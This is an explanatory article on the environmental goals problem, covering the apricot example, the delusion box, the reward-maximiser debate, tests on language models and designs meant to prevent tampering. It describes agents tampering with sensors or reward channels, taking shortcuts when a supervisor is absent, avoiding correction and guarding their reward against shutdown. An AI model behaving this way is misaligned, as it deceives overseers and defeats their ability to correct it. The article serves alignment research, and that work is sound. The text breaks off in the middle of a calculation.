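# The environmental goals problem: why agents rewarded through their sensors may tamper with them

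## Goals in the world and rewards through sensors

The environmental goals problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. People usually want an AI system to bring about some state of the world, but its training depends on what reaches its sensors. A sufficiently capable system may get more reward by controlling the sensors than by doing the task.

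*Environmental goals*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a simple example. A designer wants an agent, a system that takes in data and chooses actions, to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera. When a human observer sees an apricot on the plate, they press a button that sends the agent a reward signal of 1 instead of 0. Training strengthens whatever behaviour makes the signal 1.

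This works as long as the observer presses the button when there is a real apricot on the plate and at no other time. Learning to get the reward is then the same thing as learning to deliver apricots. Arbital lists four ways for the two to come apart:

- The agent makes cheap fake apricots that fool the observer.
- The agent gains control of the physical button.
- The agent changes the link between the button and its own input, so that an untouched button registers as a pressed one.
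- The agent gains control of the reward channel and writes the 1s into it directly.

The designer intended the only effective way to get the reward to require a real apricot. A weak agent has no other way to get it, but a more capable agent does, and its training so far has not taught it that the other ways are off limits.

### Percepts, causes and goals

A percept is all the input the agent receives at one moment, which here is the camera image and the reward signal. The reward is the number that training pushes the agent to increase, and the reward function is the rule or program that computes that number from information about the world. In the apricot case, the reward function is the human observer's judgement, and the button transmits its output.

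The apricot is a latent variable, a feature of the world that the agent cannot observe directly but can infer from its percepts, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. A capable agent will typically make such inferences with a world model, an internal representation of the state of the world and how actions change it.

A sensory goal is a function of the agent's percepts, such as "the reward signal reads 1". An environmental goal is about the world outside the agent, such as "there is an apricot on the plate". Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, express this contrast in symbols. The intended reward R*(s) depends on s, the true state of the world, while the implemented reward R̃(o) depends only on o, the observation. Their agent optimises R̃ without ever observing R*.

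A good world model does not turn a sensory goal into an environmental one. An agent can know that the thing on the plate is plastic and still put it there because plastic earns the press. The problem is the agent's goal, and better knowledge of the world only helps the agent pursue it more effectively.

The same ambiguity appears when a teacher trains a system with labelled examples instead of rewards. In Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), a teacher shows an AI system strawberries and other objects through a webcam. The teacher means to convey that a strawberry is among the causes of the image. But the system could equally well learn that the goal is a certain arrangement of pixels, which it could achieve by putting a picture in front of the webcam.

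### Tampering and gaming

Unintended reward can come from false information (input tampering), a corrupted reward function (reward function tampering) or a badly written reward function (reward gaming).

Input tampering means changing how percepts relate to the world, so that the reward function receives false information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical case of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The reward function is unchanged and still rewards arrival, but it receives a false position.

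Reward function tampering means changing the reward function, its output, or the feedback that trains it. In another of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. It works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward.

In reward gaming, an agent exploits a badly specified reward rule without interfering with the reward process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a language model learns to write long explanations because the reward model, a program that scores its answers during training, associates verbosity with quality. The reward model receives no false information, since the answers really are long.

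By these definitions, the fake apricots are input tampering because they give the observer false information about the plate. The other routes on Arbital's list are reward function tampering because they interfere with the observer's output on its way to the agent, without affecting the observer's judgement.

The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking, the usual umbrella term for earning reward in unintended ways, calls for a more careful specification of the objective. Control over the measurement calls for an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it, because even a perfectly specified reward function does not help if the agent can replace it.

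Usage in the field is looser than this. Africa and Ting treat manipulation of the measurement, which they call wireheading, as a subset of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploiting a flawed reward signal and exploiting a poorly constrained environment, and calls the boundary fuzzy. Even Everitt and colleagues, who exclude gaming from tampering in their introduction, later describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which the agent fools the reward function with false input.

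The hardest case to classify is an agent holding a photograph of an apricot in front of a working camera. The camera still transmits whatever is in front of it, so this would not count as input tampering if the term meant breaking or rewiring a sensor.

Everitt and colleagues still count this as tampering, because their definition concerns only the relation between the input and the features of the world that matter to the task. One way to check that relation is to ask whether changing a relevant feature would change the input. Taking the apricot off the plate changes the image before the photograph is put in front of the camera, but not afterwards, even though the camera still records whatever is in front of its lens.

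Some changes in that relation are harmless. An agent that turns its head, for example, changes what it can learn about the plate from its camera. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond an intended range. Whether an agent has tampered depends partly on what the designers intended, so it cannot be determined by inspecting the hardware alone.

In a small grid-based game that illustrates the problem, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it appears to have brought to a goal area. The agent sees four tiles at a time. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, much like taping a small picture to part of a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, where the reward function counts them.

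Africa and Ting call an action task-focused if it affects observations only by changing the state of the world. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a photograph in front of a lens is part of the state of the world, so putting it there would count as task-focused. They also cite a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object, and they classify this as reward hacking, not wireheading. Under the test of task-relevant features, the gripper is the same kind of case as the photograph, since the image looks the same whether or not the gripper holds anything.

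### Where the problem comes from

People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, did much of the groundwork in 2016. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a companion to the Arbital page on causal goal concepts. It follows the chain of causes from a strawberry, through a person who sees and classifies it, to the press of a button that labels it as a positive example. The designer wants to indicate the strawberry but can only do so through the button press. A realistic plastic strawberry would also lead to a press, as would a small robot that pushes the button.

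*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch, 2016), a research agenda with eight topics, states the problem more formally in section 2.4, on "generalizable environmental goals". In its example, designers use a camera, a scale and a human who presses a button to train a system to put food in a room. An object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich from both the camera's angle and the human's would pass all three checks. Taylor et al. write that the training data "suggest, but do not precisely specify" the goal of putting food in the room.

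Taylor and colleagues trace the entire reward hacking problem to a failure to specify suitable environmental goals. They use "reward hacking" to mean that a system takes control of the physical mechanism that dispenses reward and alters it. Their diagnosis seems right for that case, because an agent whose goal was the apricot itself would gain nothing by seizing the button. But the claim is too strong if the term is used in its broader current sense. A designer who wants good answers but asks for long ones has specified a real feature of the world, but the wrong one, and an agent with no interest in its sensors would still produce long answers.

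### Arbital's toy problem

Arbital also gives a version of the problem simple enough for a researcher to program, though the page presents it as untested. At each time step, the environment has latent variables E₁ to Eₙ. The goal is E₁, which equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated percept S, which represents the video camera, and a simple percept R, the reward. It then takes an action A. The environment's next state depends on its current state and on A.

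In an initial training phase the designers restrict the agent's actions. If an action is a list of numbers, for instance, they might clip each number to the range from 0 to 0.5. Under this restriction only the first m environmental variables ever change, and the rest stay at zero. While they do, the reward is exactly what the designers intended:

if Eₘ₊₁ = … = Eₙ = 0, then R = E₁.

Later the designers remove the restriction, and the agent can change the remaining variables. R gives a reward for some non-zero values of these variables even when E₁ is 0, and the agent can get this reward more often than the reward for apricots.

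Some invented numbers show what follows. Let the last variable, Eₙ, stand for a weight resting on the reward button. In training the agent cannot lift the weight. It handles apricots clumsily and gets a real one onto the plate on 60% of steps. Once its actions are unrestricted, a stronger arm raises that figure to 80%. The same arm can also put the weight on the button, which earns reward on 95% of steps (the weight sometimes slips) and leaves the plate empty. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that pursues R and an agent that pursues E₁ would do as follows:

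| Agent and phase | Steps with reward | Steps with a real apricot |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent, restricted actions | 600 | 600 |
| Agent pursuing R, unrestricted actions | 950 | 0 |
| Agent pursuing E₁, unrestricted actions | 800 | 800 |

During training the two agents behave the same way. Afterwards the agent pursuing R stops delivering apricots, while the agent pursuing E₁ gives up 150 steps of reward to keep delivering them. A supervisor who looked only at the reward would judge the agent pursuing R to be better. According to Arbital, current training methods can be expected to produce this agent, which makes apricots early on and turns to the easier interventions later.

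The agent pursuing R switches to tampering once tampering earns reward more often than delivering apricots does. If the weight slipped so often that tampering earned reward on only 40% of steps, the agent would go on delivering apricots, and a test at that stage would reveal no problem.

For this reason Arbital requires a solution to keep working as the agent's range of action grows. Taylor and colleagues apply a similar standard to their whole agenda. They consider a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it relies on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of a particular strategy. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the agenda, describes the aim as a system that keeps getting better at producing a sandwich and never reaches a point where it has an incentive to do something else. This demanding standard is meant for systems much more capable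 than those of 2016, and someone building a fruit-packing arm that will never learn anything new could reasonably ignore it.

Arbital requires the agent to use its wider range of action to obtain E₁ more effectively, as the agent in the last row of the table does, as well as avoid tampering. This rules out switching off all learning at the end of training. An agent that had stopped learning would never touch the button, but it would stay at 600 apricots per 1,000 steps whatever its arm could do.

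A further condition is that the agent must be able to interfere with its sensors. Suppose the programmer of the toy problem puts a scale under the plate and, perhaps without much thought, gives the agent no way to tamper with it. An agent might then learn the goal "the scale reads 50 grams". It would deliver 800 apricots and ignore the button, just as an agent that pursued E₁ would, but its goal would still be a sensory one. It would appear to succeed only because the programmer made the link between the scale and the world unbreakable, and few such links are unbreakable outside a simulation. Arbital gives the example of an agent that puts a TV screen in front of whichever sensor matters. In the toy problem, an agent that could tamper with the scale could simply put a 50-gram stone on it.

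The toy problem requires that the agent at some point be able to interfere with every sensor, including any channel the designers add to warn them of reward tampering, as in Arbital's own proposal for teaching an agent to avoid it. Adding sensors therefore does not remove the difficulty. Taylor and colleagues consider increasingly elaborate sensor systems unlikely to scale to highly capable AI. They look instead for a system that would give a low rating to any strategy for fooling all its sensors at once, even if it found one that worked. The agent need not be able to interfere with every sensor from the start. The designers may therefore rely early on on signals that it cannot yet affect, provided that what it learns from them still holds once it can.

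## The argument that a reward maximiser will take over its inputs, and the objections

In Arbital's toy problem, the agent pursuing R gave up on apricots because a weight on the button paid better. The general argument that a capable agent will do something similar has four premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions for the percepts they will bring.
2. It can produce the rewarded percept without producing the intended result.
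3. It knows that it can.
4. That route pays better than doing the task.

If all four hold, the agent tampers. A more capable agent tends to be more able to tamper and more likely to know that it can, and it often gains more from tampering. Most of the disagreement is about whether greater capability also makes an agent care about its percepts, which is much less clear.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau put the argument in mathematical form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what a near-perfect reward maximiser would do.

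Ring and Orseau place a device they call the delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. One part of every action acts on the world, and the other is a program that the box runs on the incoming percept before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to overwrite the reward with a 1 at every step.

The agent does not know in advance that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r be the reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects from leaving an existing box alone. Using the box brings a reward of 1 if the box exists, so this option is worth at least p. Leaving it alone brings r if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so that option is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once

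p > pr + (1 − p), which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects a reward of r = 0.5 from honest work will use the box if p is above about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, p must be above about 0.91. At r = 1, no value of p is high enough, because using the box cannot increase its reward.

These thresholds are upper limits, and the real ones could be far lower. The calculation assumes that honest work earns the full reward in a world without a box, and that an agent which tries a non-existent box earns nothing. Suppose instead that a failed attempt uses up only one step. An agent with 1,000 steps ahead of it, earning 0.9 per step, can expect 900 from honest work. If it spends the first step trying the box, it gets 1,000 if the box works, or 899.1 if there is no box and it goes back to honest work. Trying the box has the higher expected reward once p exceeds 0.9/100.9, or just under 1%.

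Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its percepts | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Yes, if it can fake the observations sooner than it can earn them |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
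| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because output it wrote itself tells it nothing about the world |

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal but still uses the box. The value of reaching its goal halves with each step of delay. If faking the right observations takes 7 steps and getting them without the box takes 10, the box is worth using once p exceeds 2⁷⁻¹⁰, or one in eight. Removing the reward signal therefore does not solve the problem if the goal is still a function of what the agent observes.

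The knowledge-seeking agent complicates this argument a little, because its goal is also a function of its percept history. The argument seems to depend on whether an agent can satisfy its goal by writing its own percepts. The knowledge-seeking agent is still not much use to someone who wants apricots, since its goal does not include delivering them.

Ring and Orseau offer most of these results as "arguments" rather than theorems. They also build most of the premises into the model: the reward agent cares about its percepts by definition, the box makes tampering possible, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to make p as high as necessary. The model does show that an agent can tamper without making an error of reasoning.

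### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Unlike AIXI, a trained system does not have "maximise reward" written into it as a goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training will not normally produce a reward optimiser, which it defines as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

The argument rests on the fact that, during training, the learning algorithm strengthens the computations that led to reward. Suppose a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever the agent puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations the agent used to recognise, grasp and drop the trash. The agent may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. If it has come to care about clearing trash, it has a reason not to press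 the button itself, because doing so would train it to press the button and ignore the trash.

One reply is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, and so for agents that seek it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours an agent that seeks red objects just as much as it favours one that seeks reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly do not pursue it. In Arbital's toy problem, likewise, the agent pursuing R and the agent pursuing E₁ earn the same reward throughout training, so their reward gives no reason to expect the first rather than the second.

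Turner accepts that AIXI would tamper, but doubts that real training produces anything close to AIXI. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward without planning through a world model. The essay also leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Turner says an agent could learn to seek reward if it is already thinking about reward when it earns some, because training will strengthen those thoughts. A language model that has read about rewards and test scores could have such thoughts from the start, so leaving this case open seems to me a substantial gap in the defence.

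In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach the opposite conclusion about an agent that treats its reward as evidence of its goal. Cohen explains their main example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything that has happened so far fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees. To decide between them, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and the reward then matches the number on the paper.

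Every reward reaches the agent through the camera, so whenever the two hypotheses disagree, the evidence favours the hypothesis that the reward is what the camera sees. This is why Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the humans. The designers could add a button that marks a reward as mistaken, but the agent could then adopt the slightly longer hypothesis that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button.

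In Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), a defence of the paper, the argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, taking account of what learning costs and what it brings.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intend and against the one about the physical signal.
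4. An experiment to tell the two apart costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions imply an agent that runs the experiment and concludes that its reward depends on what the camera sees. The other two are meant to show that the agent could then seize control of its reward despite human resistance. Cohen concedes that the paper should have separately listed the assumption that such an experiment is possible. An agent that has stopped receiving reward cannot run the experiment, so it would have to hedge by putting a 1 in front of the camera while also trying to raise the number on the box.

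Cohen answers Turner and Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to work out quickly what earns reward and pursue it. Cohen calls this deliberate optimisation of reward, and expects an agent that finds the strategy useful in games to try it elsewhere. The objectors reply that people approach a new game with prior ideas about what counts as success and update them as they play. Cohen answers that this amounts to deliberately optimising reward when reward measures success.

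Seeking a high score amounts to the same thing as trying to play well only as long as nobody can cheat. A keen player may study a new game's scoring rules closely without wanting to edit the scoreboard. Working out where reward comes from is useful for many goals, but the argument for tampering needs an agent that cares more about the reward than the task. Cohen also suggests that the objectors wrongly treat humans as pure reinforcement learners, when many human drives are innate. That may weaken their appeal to human behaviour, but the trash example does not depend on that appeal.

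The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" are two descriptions of the same agent. Read this way, Turner is denying the third assumption, about bias. Cohen agrees that the assumption fails for a program that has only encountered chess positions, because a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler to represent than a planet with a computer simulating chess. An agent that works in the physical world has to represent cameras and computers anyway, so the unwanted hypothesis adds little complexity. For these agents, Cohen's essay, which uses deliberately optimistic figures, still allows a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of the extremely advanced ones whose developers take no care to avoid it.

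Cohen responds to the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that organisms actually live. A training algorithm with a world model can generate situations in which an old proxy no longer leads to reward, and correct the agent before it meets them. This is a good reason to expect future agents to track reward more closely than people track genetic fitness. But such training leads to tampering only if the generated situations include tampering and count it as a success. Turner would keep the button out of the agent's reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do, which is one way to keep such cases out of early training.

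Cohen and colleagues' argument looks sound to me for an agent that plans by predicting its reward and keeps learning from that reward what to aim at. Developers could build such agents. If training has only shaped a system's habits, the argument leaves open whether reward is its goal.

### Ability, knowledge and payoff

An agent that cares about its reward may still need accurate percepts. If it replaced its camera feed with a picture of an apricot, it could no longer see where it was going. This objection applies to only some designs. Ring and Orseau point out that their reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the percept intact, while their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, and so blind themselves. Ring and Orseau suggest that if the world also contains threats to the agent, the goal-seeking agent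 might first look for somewhere safe and use the delusion box there.

The agent might also never discover that it can tamper. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy typically assume that the agent tries everything, and Turner notes that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. But an agent with a good world model can infer that a wire carries its reward without ever cutting one. As the thousand-step example shows, it may then need little confidence to find an experiment worthwhile. An agent whose only actions are chess moves is much safer in this respect, since it is hard to see how a chess move could test a theory about the computer.

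Finally, faking may take more effort than doing the job. If the apricots are in a bowl next to the plate, a reward maximiser has no reason to make a plastic one. The incentive to fake is greatest on hard tasks, where honest work earns little reward.

Whether an agent tampers may also depend on what happens if it is caught. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that people would switch off an agent if they noticed it tampering, so tampering that leaves people in control is a poor way to get long-term reward. An agent that is able to tamper and cares only about reward could therefore still behave well for as long as it expects people to intervene. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards lacks this reason for restraint and might tamper if that would raise its reward quickly.

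An agent that has successfully tampered with its reward may still be dangerous. Once the box supplies the maximum reward, the main thing the agent can lose is its ability to keep collecting it. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code, and argue that the optimal reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. Cohen expects an advanced agent to keep diverting resources to protect its reward, even against comets, because some small risk always remains. Both conclusions assume that the agent plans far ahead and never regards its reward as secure enough.

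### Tests on language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small test environments from 2017, so that language models can play them as text. In the environments relevant here, it records both an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted.

One environment, Tomato Watering, is close to a delusion box. The agent's job is to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket that makes all the tomatoes appear watered. That is input tampering, because the observed reward rises while the plants stay dry. Four models played it with no training on the task, over 100 episodes from five random seeds:

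| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The highest possible scores are roughly 55 observed and 15 hidden. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The gaps are weak evidence that the models were pursuing reward, because the prompt gave them the grid, their own symbol and the four possible moves, but no goal and no explanation of what earned reward. A model could have moved onto the bucket by chance. A model that could predict the bucket's effect and aimed only to maximise observed reward would presumably have scored much closer to 55.

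A score can be very misleading about an agent's motives. In another environment, which tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a near-perfect hidden reward of 41.27. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on observed reward. They left out Tomato Watering, so the study does not show whether training on reward teaches a model to tamper with its inputs. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. Before training, the models scored near the floor on both the observed and hidden measures. Afterwards the largest model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, in a run that the researchers stopped early to save computing costs. The models gamed the environment by taking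 the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, but they did not interfere with the supervisor or the reward.

The trained models also did not look much like reward maximisers. In Island Navigation, where observed and hidden reward are the same, most of them learned to walk into the water. This ends the episode and so avoids the small penalty for each further step, but reaching the goal would have earned about 45. Only one run of the largest model reached it. In Absent Supervisor, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the point at which the model settled on the shortcut. These results fit Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever the model happens to do early on better than they fit the idea of an agent investigating where its reward comes from. Cohen could fairly respond that models that walk into the water instead of reaching the goal are far from generating hypotheses at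 a human level.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), does include tampering itself. It sorts reward hacking into four levels, and the highest covers agents that rewrite tests, exploit logs or find misleading camera angles. Rewriting the tests that determine the reward is reward function tampering, while finding misleading camera angles is input tampering. Wang and colleagues expect exploitation to move up these levels as models become more capable. That prediction is relevant to whether agents can tamper and whether tampering would increase their reward, but much less to what their goals are. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test may be pursuing reward, or it may have learned that its job is to make the tests pass.

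Turner's definition suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could tell a model that its job is to water tomatoes, explain what the bucket does, and train it with the bucket out of reach. Then they could make the bucket available and see whether the model keeps watering when faking it earns more reward. Stating the task makes a difference. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in a boat-racing environment, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. If the model stopped watering, and made similar choices across many other tasks, that would be strong evidence for the premise that trained agents act for their percepts. If it kept watering, that would count against the premise, unless the model expected someone to notice it using the bucket.

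## Designs that remove the reason to tamper

Designers can make tampering harder, or they can build an agent that gains nothing from it. They can make it harder by adding a second camera, locking the reward button in a box or encrypting the reward channel. Taylor and colleagues doubt that more elaborate sensors will scale. Extra sensors make a convincing fake harder to produce but no less rewarding, so they protect the reward only until the agent can fool them. Everitt and colleagues likewise expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most attempts to isolate or encrypt the reward process.

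### Training an agent not to tamper

Arbital suggests keeping ordinary reinforcement learning and adding a warning signal. The designers repeatedly widen the agent's range of action, each time giving it a new and easier way to get the reward R without an apricot. During the first few widenings, the agent also receives a signal Q, intended to mean "that was a fake way of obtaining R". The designers then switch Q off and continue widening. They hope the agent has learned either not to tamper with R or to pursue the apricots that R stands for, and that it will apply this lesson to tricks nobody has flagged.

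Since Q can flag any kind of fake, the method could work against both input tampering and reward function tampering. It assumes that the designers can recognise the fakes while the agent is still weak, and that the agent generalises as they hope. The second assumption looks more doubtful, because an agent that had only learned to get R without setting off Q would behave perfectly while Q was on, but would have no reason to refuse any fake once Q was off.

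In a remark on the page, Yudkowsky raises a different worry, that the agent may learn only to avoid its own interference. If a visitor sits on the reward button, the reward arrives without the agent tampering with anything, so the agent may stop delivering apricots. Yudkowsky is more hopeful that an agent would keep delivering them if it had learned which cause of its percepts was the goal. He still recommends trying the method, because nobody had done so at the time and it was much closer to what existing software could do. In the best case, the agent would learn to identify the right cause as a way of avoiding tampering.

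### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent has a reason to rewrite its reward function if it expects the new function to score its later actions. One design removes that reason by having the agent predict where each plan would lead and score the result with its current reward function. Installing a function that always returns the maximum would then not raise a plan's score. Everitt and colleagues trace this approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

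Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and Θₜ the reward function at that time. At time k, a standard agent maximises the sum of future rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while this agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user standing on the grid will correct the function if the agent comes by. The agent can also change the function itself, by stepping on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. Three agents behave as follows:

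- A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
- An agent that uses its present function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that uses its present function, and plans as if that function will govern all its later actions, neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

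Removing the reason to rewrite a reward function can therefore create a reason to protect it, including its mistakes. An agent that plans as if the function will never change avoids this problem if the function depends only on the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second condition fails if, for example, other people can read the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

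This design does not prevent input tampering. If the current reward function computes reward from camera images, it will give a high score to a future in which a photograph of an apricot is in front of the lens.

### Reward computed from a world model

To deal with false percepts, Hibbard (2011) proposes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent compute its utility, the number it tries to maximise, from a model of its environment. The agent infers this model from everything it has done and observed. Hibbard compares this to being confident that his dogs are resting in the kitchen when he can neither see nor hear them. He cares about the dogs themselves, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about how they are.

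In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v, and earns a utility of 1 whenever its action matches r, which it cannot see. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, v takes the previous value of r, and s follows a fixed rule that fails 1% of the time. The agent also has a simple delusion box, meaning it can overwrite what it sees.

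Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box. While the agent watches s, it always knows the next value of r. If it overwrites its view, it has to extrapolate, and its errors accumulate. It would be right 99% of the time on the second step after it last saw s, about 97% on the fifth, and eventually only half the time.

The agent's reason to keep observing comes from that 1% of unpredictability. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything. It would gain no utility by deluding itself, but it would have no reason to avoid it. Hibbard also acknowledges that the case for the design rests on examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents.

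Designers also have to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can only supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on the agent to match it to something in the model later. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For instance, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a good answer for gross errors, but it is less convincing for a model that is accurate enough to prevent such accidents yet wrong about the one variable that determines the agent's utility.

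Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal as belief-based reward and apply it to the grid with the fake diamonds. The agent can deliver the grid's one real diamond in two moves, one up and one to the right, and then earn 1 per step. Or it can fill its view with four fakes and stand where all of them fall within the goal area, which earns 4 per step. If arranging this takes 15 moves, tampering would earn more than delivering the real diamond in any episode of 20 steps or longer.

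| Situation | Reward per step, computed from the view | Reward per step, computed from accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Real diamond in the goal area, clear view | 1 | 1 |
| No real diamond in the goal area, four fakes in view | 4 | 0 |

Belief-based reward works here only if the agent keeps track of the real diamond behind the fakes. The agent starts with a clear view, and trying to add a fifth fake removes all the others, so it needs to remember where the real diamond is to predict what it would see after that.

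Everitt and colleagues reason with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how the agent's actions can affect the world and, through it, the agent's rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from an action to a reward. Two of their claims matter most for input tampering:

- Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have a reason to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.
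- Claim 9 is that an agent with belief-based reward has no reason to influence its own world model, as long as it plans as if it will always use its present model. The reward function must also be fixed, and the model must affect the world only through the agent's actions.

Claim 6 needs the word "may" because an influence might not benefit the agent even when the diagram has a path, since the actual effect could be zero. When there is no path, the influence cannot benefit the agent, so a diagram can only rule out an incentive.

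Claim 9 solves input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. This may be hard when those beliefs are numbers inside a neural network. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. Even with a stable model, the agent could earn unintended reward by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets.

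Designers then have to interpret the agent's beliefs instead of protecting its camera. This is some progress because, according to Claim 9, the agent has no reason to corrupt those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues also combine belief-based reward with evaluation by the current reward function, and argue that under reasonable assumptions the resulting agent has no reason for either kind of tampering.

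### Reward as evidence about the goal

Belief-based reward still requires someone to supply the right reward function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead describes an agent that learns its goal from the rewards it receives. The agent starts with a set of candidate goals, gives each a probability, and treats each reward as evidence about which goal is correct.

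This is not enough by itself, because an agent can tamper with evidence. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess-playing agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the true goal, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a false goal, under which losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose deliberately and set its reward sensor to read 1. Only the false goal is consistent with a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent will become certain of that goal and value the loss at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

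They therefore allow an action only if two forecasts agree in every state it might lead to: the agent's forecast of the reward it will receive, and the forecast implied by its current beliefs about the goal. If the sensor is stuck at 1, the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1. But its beliefs about the goal imply only a 1/3 chance of that reward after a loss, so the constraint forbids the action. With a working sensor, losing is worth

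2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

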